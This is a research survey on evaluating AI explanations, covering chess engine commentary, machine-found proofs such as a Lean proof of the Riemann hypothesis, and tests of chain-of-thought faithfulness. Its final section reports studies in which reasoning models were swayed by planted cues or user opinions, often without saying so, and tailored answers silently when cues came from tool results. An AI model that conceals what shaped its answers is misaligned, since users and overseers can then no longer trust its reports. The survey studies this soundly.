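To teach the model what an explanation looks like, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol explain 15,000 positions and kept the explanations that recommended reasonable moves. They then ran seven rounds of "iterative distillation". In each round, the model picked three promising moves in a position and explained the position that followed each one. Another language model merged the three explanations into one account of the original position, with instructions to add nothing new. If Stockfish judged that the merged account contained a better line of play than the model's first attempt, the researchers added the account to the training data for the next round. The model gradually learned to produce in one attempt what it could previously find only by looking ahead. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

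The Stockfish filter compares only moves, so a false reason attached to a good line can pass the filter and become training data. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that errors about chess ideas can spread this way.

Their evaluation has three parts:

- **Accuracy** is whether the recommended move is good. They estimated it from playing strength, in 32 games against eight engines.
- **Substantiation** is whether the explanation backs up its move with a sound line of play. A line fails if any move in it lowers the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points.
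- **Coherence** covers the prose. An LLM judge gave scores from 1 to 5 for the moves and replies discussed (structural coherence), the use of chess ideas such as pins and forks (conceptual coherence) and fluency.

| Model | Rating | First move sound, puzzles | Whole line sound, puzzles | Structural coherence | Conceptual coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 |
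| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 |

Ratings from 32 games are imprecise. QUEEN's rating has a standard error of about 80 points if no games are drawn, and somewhat less with draws. Its lead of 626 points over GPT-5.6-Sol is far too large to be luck, but 32 games are too few to tell whether QUEEN is weaker or stronger than the median grandmaster.

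QUEEN's advantage over GPT-5.6-Sol on the puzzles seems to lie in finding the move rather than in showing why it works. QUEEN chose a sound first move about ten percentage points more often, but its lead was under four points when the whole line had to be sound. When the first move was sound, the rest of the line was also sound 75 percent of the time for QUEEN and 79 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol. This comparison is imperfect because the models got different puzzles right, and QUEEN's extra successes may have been on harder ones.

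### Whether playing strength is a fair proxy

Bhaskar and colleagues use playing strength to measure whether a model recommends good moves, which is reasonable. Move quality matters because even a well-written argument for a blunder will hurt a player who follows it. But they also conclude that QUEEN's explanations are better than those of frontier language models. Playing strength isn't enough to support that conclusion, because Stockfish would get the highest rating without explaining anything.

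The table shows that stronger play does not guarantee better explanations. GPT-5.6-Luna plays 875 points worse than QUEEN but scored higher for its use of chess ideas. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, may have favoured its own explanations and those of a related model, but it also scored Gemini-3.1-Pro well above QUEEN.

In one example, QUEEN recommended moving the queen to c2 and described a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square. Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The recommendation doesn't depend on this mistake, so a test of playing strength wouldn't detect it, but a beginner who relied on the description would learn something false.

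Playing strength also doesn't show whether the written reasons influenced the choice of move. Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's move and justify it afterwards. They took 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value and found that QUEEN differed from Leela's first choice in 53.8 percent of them. So QUEEN does not simply copy that choice, but it could still select a move in some other way and justify it later. Since QUEEN writes its analysis before stating its move, a more direct test would be to alter the analysis and see whether the move changes.

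Another way to test an explanation is to measure how well people play with its help. Cui and colleagues had 30 university students solve puzzles from a chess manual. The students worked with no help, with the manual's own description of the solution, or with a description that OpenAI's o3 model wrote from a small tree of engine lines. Stockfish evaluated the final position, and the researchers converted its evaluation to a win probability.

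A student can do well by memorizing one sequence of moves, so the researchers also used a stricter procedure. At each of the opponent's turns, they tried Stockfish's three best replies and continued with the one the student handled worst. Students averaged 0.44 without help, 0.51 with o3's descriptions and 0.53 with the manual's. Perfect play would have scored 0.72. When the opponent always played the best reply, students scored higher with o3's descriptions (0.60) than with the manual's (0.57). These differences between descriptions are small compared with the spread among students, but the benefit of having a description is much clearer.

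When o3 was the reader, it did better with its own descriptions under both procedures. A language model may therefore be a poor substitute for a human reader in judging which of two explanations is better.

Unlike playing strength, this measure shows whether a reader can use an explanation. But these descriptions could name the moves to play, so a student might follow one perfectly without learning anything that would help in another position. In a separate experiment on 100 puzzles, o3 scored 0.62 without help, 0.65 with descriptions based on general themes such as forks, and 0.81 with descriptions based on engine lines, which are specific to the position.

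### Testing whether an idea carries over to new positions

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score the general idea behind a move. They ask what becomes true after the best move but not after a weaker alternative. The answer has to be a "motif", a property that a position either has or lacks, such as a trapped bishop. A language model writes each motif as a short program that a computer can apply to any board.

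They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gives an advantage of about one pawn and the alternative loses that advantage. For each position, Stockfish generated continuations of both moves, which provided three kinds of board:

- **Positives** follow the best move and keep the advantage.
- **Negatives** follow the weaker move.
- **Nearby negatives** start out like the positives, but a later weak move throws the advantage away.

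The motif should be true of the positives and false of both kinds of negative. The model is given four positives and four negatives while it writes its motifs. The test uses 24 other boards, with eight positives and eight of each kind of negative, and the motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of these three groups.

Suppose the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of seven of the eight positives and false of six of the eight negatives, but true of all eight nearby negatives, where the advantage has gone. The accuracies are 7/8, 6/8 and 0/8, so the score is zero, even though the first two make the motif appear to describe what is good about the best move. An average would have given it 54 percent, and would even give 67 percent to a motif that is never true of any board.

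When Press and Golubev prompted models directly, most motifs failed in this way. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2 percent. One of Fable 5's motifs checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. This matched the examples the model had been given but also held for every nearby negative.

Their alternative method, BinProp, first builds a collection of motifs from 200,000 positions, half of them clearly winning for the player to move and half clearly losing. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program counts how often it is true in each half. "Ahead in material", for example, is true of 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap between the two percentages is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. After 100 proposals, it explains a move by choosing up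 to three motifs that fit the example boards and have large gaps.

With BinProp, Fable 5's score rose to 29.6 percent, the highest of the eight models. All eight improved, by 15.7 percentage points on average, although the interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's improvement included zero. The method also helped all eight models in Go, where Fable 5's score rose from 15.9 to 31.4 percent. In draughts it helped seven models, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5 to 24.1 percent.

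These percentages need a baseline that Press and Golubev do not give. If a meaningless motif were true or false of each board at random, each of its three accuracies would average 50 percent, and the lowest of the three would average about 35 percent, which is higher than any model's chess score. A random motif can outscore a real one because the boards from one starting position resemble each other. A real motif is often true of almost all of them or false of almost all of them, and so scores zero, whereas a random one gets some of each kind right. The rise from 3.1 to 29.6 percent shows that BinProp produced fewer motifs of the pawn-on-d6 type, but not that a typical BinProp motif distinguishes good boards from bad ones better than chance.

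Another experiment gives better evidence that the motifs contain real chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of ten BinProp motifs and checked how often each evaluator preferred the continuation of Stockfish's best move. Sets with higher generalization scores agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66).

Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, also chose between a BinProp explanation and a directly prompted one from the same model. They saw two positions and judged which text better explained why one was better for White or Black. In 232 choices, they preferred BinProp 59.9 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 48.5 to 70.9. Since the interval includes 50, the study does not establish that strong players prefer BinProp's explanations. The players preferred the explanation with the higher generalization score at almost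 the same rate, 60.8 percent (49.8 to 71.5).

Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6 percent, but the interval widened to 48.4–94.7 percent. Even a clear preference would have shown only that the players found the explanations more plausible, because nobody tested whether reading them helped the players do anything better.

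The players also evaluated something different from what the score measures. The score comes from running the program, while the players read a text that a language model had polished from the program's results. If the language model describes a good motif in a confusing way, the score does not change.

Press and Golubev also scored engine-based plans of the kind that Cui and colleagues had tested on students. They had Fable 5 write the plans and converted the plans' claims into motifs, which scored 2.4 percent. Plans like these had helped students play, so the low score mainly reflects a difference in purpose, since a plan is advice for one position and a motif is supposed to apply to others. Researchers should test tactical advice by how readers play in that position, but they need new positions to test general lessons.

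### Whether the engine used the idea

A motif can carry over perfectly even if it played no part in the engine's decision. Press and Golubev state that their score does not test whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. For example, Stockfish might choose a move because of one forced sequence deep in its search, and the resulting positions might also happen to have more pressure on the enemy king. "More pressure on the king" would then be a useful lesson for a player, but it would not explain why Stockfish chose the move.

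*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that AlphaZero, like the Go networks that Tomlin and colleagues studied, represents ideas that people would recognize, although it had never seen a human game. But whether a network represents such ideas may depend on which layer is examined. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy from deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move. The deeper layers may have dropped the human concepts, or they may store them in a form that their method could not read.

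The concept vectors of Schut and colleagues are more likely to be part of AlphaZero's reasoning than Press and Golubev's motifs, because they come from AlphaZero's own internal activity. But a vector that separates good lines of play from bad ones could still be a by-product of the decision. Researchers could test this by suppressing the activity along that vector, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the preeclampsia features, and checking whether AlphaZero still plays the move. They should also suppress the activity along a random vector by the same amount, since almost any large disturbance might change the move.

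## Machine-found mathematical proofs as test cases

A computer-checked proof leaves much less room for doubt than Stockfish's evaluations, which are estimates that a deeper search sometimes overturns. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, whoever found it. Researchers can then take the answer as correct and test only whether an explanation helps anyone see why it is.

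### A checked proof with no readable version

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution. He had found it with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it the next day on four grounds: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves matches that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had already compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Anyone can run these checks without understanding the argument.

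The page counts that circulated for the Riemann text are unreliable. Alpöge first said that a written-out version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and called it unreadable "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) and *Hypothèse de Riemann* (Adrien, 2026) both report that he later admitted the figure was a "joke". He explained that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had gone for length. His explanation doesn't make clear whether he invented the number or padded a real document. Landymore puts the true length at 60,000 pages but gives no source for that number. Neither figure measures the difficulty of the argument, because a language model can write out the same Lean proof in as much detail as its user likes.

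Landymore also contrasts the text with a human attempt of under 1,000 pages. But that manuscript takes a different approach, and its author considers it far from ready, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The length of a proof limits which experiments are possible. If a machine-found proof filled only a few pages, a researcher could give some specialists the proof alone and others the proof with an explanation, and compare what the two groups learn. This comparison isn't possible with the Riemann proof, because it has no readable version. But its readers could not have worked out the result themselves, and there is a great deal in it to explain.

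### What people understand of the Riemann proof

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said within days of the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge has outlined the proof. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems built from polynomials. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, constructs a function that vanishes many times over at each point being counted. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing, and Alpöge's proof imitates it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Ideas from a simpler problem led him and Claude to try such a chain, and Claude suggested using √X links to study the primes up to X.

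The outline is an explanation that needs testing, since Lean checked the proof but not the outline. Alpöge warned that he lacks expertise in some of the mathematics, and that for those parts he was paraphrasing an account by Claude that might make no sense. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of all the files, allows a first rough check. It shows where each step of Alpöge's timeline seems to occur in the code, and grades the matches from clear to weak. Finding a step in the code is evidence that the proof contains it, but someone still has to confirm that the step does what the outline says it does.

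Experts have begun to explain the proof to each other. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about it. Still, people can check a proof long before they understand it. Stephen Wolfram used an automated prover to show that a single axiom is enough for Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. A quarter of a century later, he writes in the Wolfram Institute's *Who Can Understand the Proof* that nobody, himself included, has made much progress in understanding that proof.

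### Scoring the quality of correct proofs

For easier problems, researchers can compare many proofs of the same result. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, built ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 hard problems at the level of high-school competitions. These proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, so a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first removes solutions with a wrong answer or a gap in the argument. In a check on 200 solutions, this filter was right 93.5 percent of the time. ProofRank then compares the remaining proofs on five proxies for quality:

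- **Conciseness.** A strong model shortens the proof as much as it can without changing the argument. The word count before, divided by the word count after, measures the padding. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has a ratio of 3.5. The proof with the lower ratio wins, unless the two are within 10 percent of each other.
- **Computational ease.** GPT-OSS-120B reads two proofs of the same problem and picks the one that relies less on heavy calculation or on checking many cases.
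- **Cognitive simplicity.** The same judge picks the proof that is easier to follow, considering how advanced its techniques are and how many non-obvious connections it makes.
- **Diversity.** Each model attempts a problem four times, and GPT-OSS-120B groups the correct proofs by technique. The score is the entropy H = −Σ Pⱼ log Pⱼ, where Pⱼ is the share of the model's correct proofs that use technique j. Four proofs by one technique score zero, and four proofs by four techniques score log 4, the maximum.
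- **Adaptivity.** The model has to solve the problem by a particular technique, taken from human solutions. It succeeds if the proof is correct and makes real use of that technique.

Petrov and colleagues converted the comparisons into ratings, much as in chess. A gap of 242 points means that the higher-rated model wins about 65 percent of comparisons, and a gap of 1,800 points means that it wins about 99 percent. These are six of the 15 models:

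| Model | Problems solved | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
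| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

Models that solved more problems were also more adaptive (a rank correlation of 0.89), as expected, since adaptivity requires a correct solution. The other four proxies had correlations with accuracy of only 0.2 to 0.4. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved most of the problems, but its proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be.

A strongly worded request for brevity raised models' median conciseness rating by 1,114 points but lowered their accuracy by a median of 10.9 percentage points, and by 31.7 percentage points for the worst-affected model. The models had skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. A milder request achieved more than half of the improvement in conciseness with half the loss of accuracy.

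Petrov and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the incorrect solutions left in. The ratings of the five most accurate models then fell in 18 of 20 cases, because wrong proofs are often short and simple. The same could happen in any test that scores the style of an explanation before checking that it is right.

Adaptivity is the only score for which Petrov and colleagues claim that higher is always better. An expert may want the shortest proof, while a student needs the steps that the expert would skip. The diversity score is zero for a model with only one correct attempt at a problem, however original that attempt is. More importantly, nobody tested whether proofs with high ratings teach their readers more, so in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the scores are automatic proxies that still need to be checked in an experiment with people.

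### How much repetition a formal proof avoids

Formal proofs allow more exact measurements, because a program can count every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures how well authors use intermediate claims, which logicians call "cuts", to avoid repeating themselves. Suppose a proof needs the same 20-step argument in three places and has 40 other steps. Written out in full, it has 100 steps. If the author gives the argument once, names it and refers back to it, this removes 40 steps and adds about four, so the proof shrinks to about 64 steps.

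For each proof, Aryal computed three sizes. S is the size with every intermediate claim removed and its proof copied out wherever it is needed. A is the size when the proof keeps only those of the author's claims that save space. G is the size when a program names every repeated piece that is worth naming, including those that the author missed. For a whole collection of proofs,

realized share = Σ log₂(S/A) ÷ Σ log₂(S/G).

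In the example, naming the repeated argument can save at most log₂(100/64), or 0.64 bits. An author who named it gets the full saving, and one who copied it out three times gets none.

The realized share was 73 percent in mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people wrote. It was 31 percent in a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs. The useful claims in the AI-written proofs save slightly more per proof than mathlib's do (0.035 bits against 0.029). Their realized share is lower only because the AI-written proofs contain about three times as much repetition that naming could remove (0.115 bits against 0.039).

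Much of the extra repetition comes from Lean commands that automatically fill in routine parts of a proof, often generating the same piece many times. On proofs without these commands, the shares were 86 percent for mathlib and 55 percent for OpenAI. Mathlib is also a demanding standard, because reviewers shorten and tidy its proofs before accepting them. Less polished code from two human research projects reached 61 percent.

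Compression is at best a small part of what makes a proof readable. A saving of 0.115 bits shortens a proof by only about 8 percent, so repetition of this kind is unlikely to be the main reason people struggle with AI-written proofs. Mathematicians also value general lemmas that cover many different cases, but Aryal's method cannot detect the saving from these because it counts only exact repetition.

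An intermediate claim that saves no space can still divide a long argument into stages that a person can follow. Aryal found that 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent of mathlib's. The extra length came mostly from claims that the proof uses only once, but about three quarters of the claims in mathlib are also used only once.

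In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, and looked at which earlier results each proof relied on. About 40 percent of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13 percent in the standard English edition. Li and colleagues conclude that AI systems tend to build arguments from basic principles instead of using later, more powerful results. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, which told the models to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves basic facts unstated. In the main experiment, about 68 percent of the AI proofs followed the same path as the human proof and differed only in how detailed their citations were.

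### Testing what readers understand

None of these measures involves a reader. To test comprehension, a researcher first needs to decide what it means to understand a proof. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2023) take it to mean rationally reconstructing the plan behind the proof. A reader could follow each line and still not know the plan, so a test should require more than repeating the steps.

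*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test with 16 computer science students. Its tool links each step of a written proof to a Lean version. Readers can see every step worked out for a number they choose, trace which earlier steps a claim depends on, or choose a number that breaks an assumption and see where the proof fails. For comparison, each student also read proofs of different theorems as plain text, with the chatbot Gemini available to help. They spent 15 minutes with each tool.

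The students then answered five questions about each set of theorems from memory. They had to describe the proof in their own words, explain how its steps depend on each other, use examples to check whether a premise is necessary, examine the theorem's assumptions, and identify a strategy that related proofs share. They also put the scrambled steps of a proof back in order.

One theorem states that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer pair of factors to get p = n² + 3n and the inner pair to get p + 2, so the whole expression is p(p+2) + 1, which equals (p+1)². When asked how to generalize the theorem, one student who had used the explorable version wrote that the numbers could be spaced differently if the added constant changed too. With numbers spaced two apart, for example, the constant has to be 16, as in 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 11². A student who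 had used the chatbot kept the "+ 1". Both students could have recited the original proof, but only the first had worked out why it needs the 1.

The graders did not know which tool a student had used. An instructor compared pairs of proof descriptions and preferred those from the explorable version in 77.5 percent of comparisons for one set of theorems and 90 percent for the other. A graduate student scored the answers to the other four questions from 0 to 3. The average score was 2.59 with explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot.

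The ordering puzzle showed no such advantage. Students put 93 percent of pairs of steps in the right relative order after using explorable proofs and 95 percent after using the chatbot. Scores this close to the maximum could hide a benefit, but a stricter count of steps in exactly the right position (59 and 64 percent) showed none either. An experiment that used only this puzzle would have found no benefit from explorable proofs.

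The comprehension scores are encouraging, but they come from 16 people and a few short proofs in school algebra. The grading of the descriptions may also favour the tool. In one comparison, the instructor marked down an answer for describing the proof in words without notation, while the explorable version shows readers formulas at every step. When a second grader rated some of the descriptions, the two graders agreed well on how detailed the descriptions were (kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on how much understanding they showed (0.56). The experiment also can't show whether the link to Lean mattered, or whether ordinary worked examples would have helped as much.

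The same kinds of questions would suit an explanation of the Riemann proof. Number theorists could say which step fails if they weaken an assumption, or try to extend the method to a related problem.

### When an explanation is too polished

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that things could still go wrong even if AI systems learn to write proofs that everyone finds clear. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having the mathematical community digest and accept it, and having the community work it into the definitive theory of the subject. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages. Its record on the third is mixed, because AI-written proofs often explain trivial points at length and the most original ones too briefly.

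Better writing would fix that, but Tao thinks that exposition can be over-optimized. In human proofs, authors usually leave signs of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction". It shows readers where to slow down and conveys tacit knowledge. Typos and clumsy phrasing are artificial friction. A system that removes both kinds produces text that is pleasant to read but hard to learn from, because the routine steps and the difficult ones look alike.

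Tao's main example is his own experience with a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain. As a young man he covered it in frustrated notes, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. This is an anecdote from an exceptional reader. Many others may have given up, and Tao might have learned even more from Bourgain's papers with a better guide.

If Tao is right, some measures of quality reward the wrong thing. ProofRank's conciseness score counts words as padding if a model can delete them without changing the logic. A remark that the next step is the hard one would lower the proof's score, although it may be the most helpful sentence in the proof.

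An experiment could test Tao's argument by giving each reader one of two versions of the same proof, either one with the author's warnings and detours or a polished one without them. Readers would rate how clear their version was, then identify the hardest step and use the method on a new problem. If Tao is right, readers of the polished version will rate it as clearer but do worse on the tasks. The right amount of difficulty probably depends on the reader. Kambhamettu and colleagues aimed for a similar balance in their tool, which does the arithmetic but leaves the reader to work out why each step holds.

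### Whether a proof has to be understood

Some philosophers think a text nobody can follow isn't fully a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have a special place in mathematics because people can, in principle, go through the argument themselves and so have reasons to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. A proof therefore has to be intelligible and shareable, with ideas that experts can grasp and discuss, and seventeen million lines of Lean do not meet this standard.

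The opposing view is that a checked proof is complete and explaining it is a separate job. In much of mathematics, researchers can use the result right away. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these became theorems in November, without anyone needing to understand why the hypothesis holds.

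Defenders of this view can also answer the point about relying on others. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof on their own machines, so they had to trust the checking software but not Alpöge, and several groups wrote their checkers independently. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians routinely rely on work outside their own expertise. Someone who runs a checker still lacks a grasp of the ideas, which they would need to use the method on another problem.

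Part of the disagreement is about the word "proof". Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) avoid this by separating a proof's formal correctness from its "epistemic value", meaning how well it serves the purposes that proofs have in mathematical practice. The Riemann proof is formally correct but so far has little epistemic value. Oddly, under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, Alpöge's argument will become a proof without any change to its text if experts come to understand it in 2027.

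The choice of definition affects who gets credit, and so who bothers to write explanations. Avigad (2026) holds in *Mathematical Understanding* that we ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, which people on both sides could accept. Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. Universities would then need a way to tell a compelling explanation from one that merely reads well. De Toffoli and Duede's standard suggests a demanding test, in which an expert goes through the argument alone and must be convinced without trusting a person or a machine. Before anyone can try this with the Riemann hypothesis, somebody must write a version of the proof that people can read.

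## Checking whether an explanation mentions what changed the answer

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers most often change one thing in the model's input, see whether the answer changes, and then look for that thing in the explanation. Checking a proof in Lean or a chess move with Stockfish does not test faithfulness.

For the pregnant patient, the test could go like this:

1. Give the model the original case and record which symptom it would ask about.
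2. Add one sentence, such as "A colleague suspects gallstones", and leave everything else alone.
3. In a new conversation, give the model the changed case and ask for an answer and an explanation.
4. Compare the two answers. If the model now asks about pain after fatty meals, the added sentence probably changed its answer.
5. Check whether the new explanation mentions the colleague's suspicion.
6. Repeat this with many cases and many changes, including changes that make no difference to the answer.

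Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer may change even when the input hasn't. Researchers can reduce the randomness or run each version several times. A planted cue should usually point to a wrong answer, because a model that switches to the right one may have solved the question on its second attempt. If a question has more than two options, a cue for option B can make the model switch from A to C, which is hard to interpret. Questions with only two options avoid this problem.

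### From planted cues to reasoning models

Later tests followed the approach of two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues inserted single words. If a word changed the answer and the explanation left it out, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

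In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic extended the cue test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. It added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions, including the user's own opinion and a supposed answer key. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the cue tended to be longer than those that did, so a long explanation may still omit what changed the answer.

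Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a cue and once with each of the six kinds of cue, for a total of 41,832 runs. The cues influenced 10,276 answers, or 29 percent of the runs that contained one. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, it was 53.9 percent when the cue was the user's opinion and 35.5 percent when the cue attributed an earlier answer to the model itself.

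A keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only about 28.6 percent of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognized. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the cue, so researchers need to state which text they scored.

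Testers also need to state how they decided whether an explanation acknowledged the cue that changed the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three automatic methods for detecting an acknowledgement. On the same 10,276 cases, the overall acknowledgement rates they found differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues that gave the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

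### What counts as a mention

A model's reasoning can mention a cue without stating a decision to act on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How...*, therefore checked for a stated decision. Their prompts asked for opinions on topics such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of the user's beliefs. "I will tailor the answer to a conservative reader" would count as a stated decision, but "The user is conservative" would not.

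The researchers varied where the cue appeared (in the user's message or in a tool result, such as an email search) and whether it was an explicit summary of the user's views or raw material, such as the emails themselves. All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was explicit, and more often when it came from the user. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also gave more answers that matched the user's view without stating the decision when the cue came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points.

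Many AI agents now read emails and files on their own, so a test that puts every cue in the user's message may overstate how often they disclose what influenced them. However, the levels Gema and colleagues report are hard to interpret. Their cues favoured each side of an issue equally often, so a model that took a side but ignored the cue would still match it half the time. Answers matched the cue between 43 and 58 percent of the time. The researchers required the model to be noncommittal when it saw no cue, which makes coincidental matches less likely but does not rule them out. If preferences in tool results influence models less than those in user messages, more of the matches there will be coincidences, and the model will have made no decision to follow the cue that it could report.

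In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make the more basic objection that a chain of thought may leave out a cue because any short account of a complicated computation is incomplete. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned cues much more often when the researchers let them generate more text, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. This suggests that the models can mention the cue, but any single explanation a user sees may still leave it out.

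The distinction between an incomplete explanation and an unfaithful one hardly matters for some purposes. A doctor who reads a sound argument for gallstones needs to know that the model would have said preeclampsia without the colleague's remark. For her, this omission is serious even if every sentence in the explanation describes a real step. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but not treat them as sufficient explanations without further checks.

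Very little evidence connects what an explanation mentions to the model's internal activity. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined 30 cases with a cue that invoked an authority and found a correlation of 0.006 between mentioning the cue and the cue's measured internal effect. The answer changed in only nine of the cases, and the paper rightly treats the result as inconclusive.

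### Why the rate of mentions misleads

Suppose researchers make 100 edits, and 20 of them change the answer. The explanation mentions 15 of those 20, but it also mentions 40 of the 80 edits that made no difference.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer unchanged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The explanation mentions 15 of the 20 edits that changed the answer, a recall of 75 percent. It leaves out 40 of the 80 edits that did not change the answer, a specificity of 50 percent. Of the 55 edits it mentions, 15 changed the answer (27 percent), compared with 5 of the 45 it leaves out (11 percent) and 20 percent of all edits. The explanation is therefore only slightly informative, despite its 75 percent recall.

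One way to combine the two rates is their geometric mean:

√(recall × specificity) = √(0.75 × 0.50) ≈ 0.61.

Another is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no quantities. Here these are whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the edit:

φ = (15 × 40 − 5 × 40) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45) ≈ 0.20.

The next table compares this explainer with three others on the same 100 edits.

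| Explainer | Recall | Specificity | Geometric mean | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 75% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Terse: mentions 8 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 | 40% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Mentions half of the edits at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Repeats the whole input | 100% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

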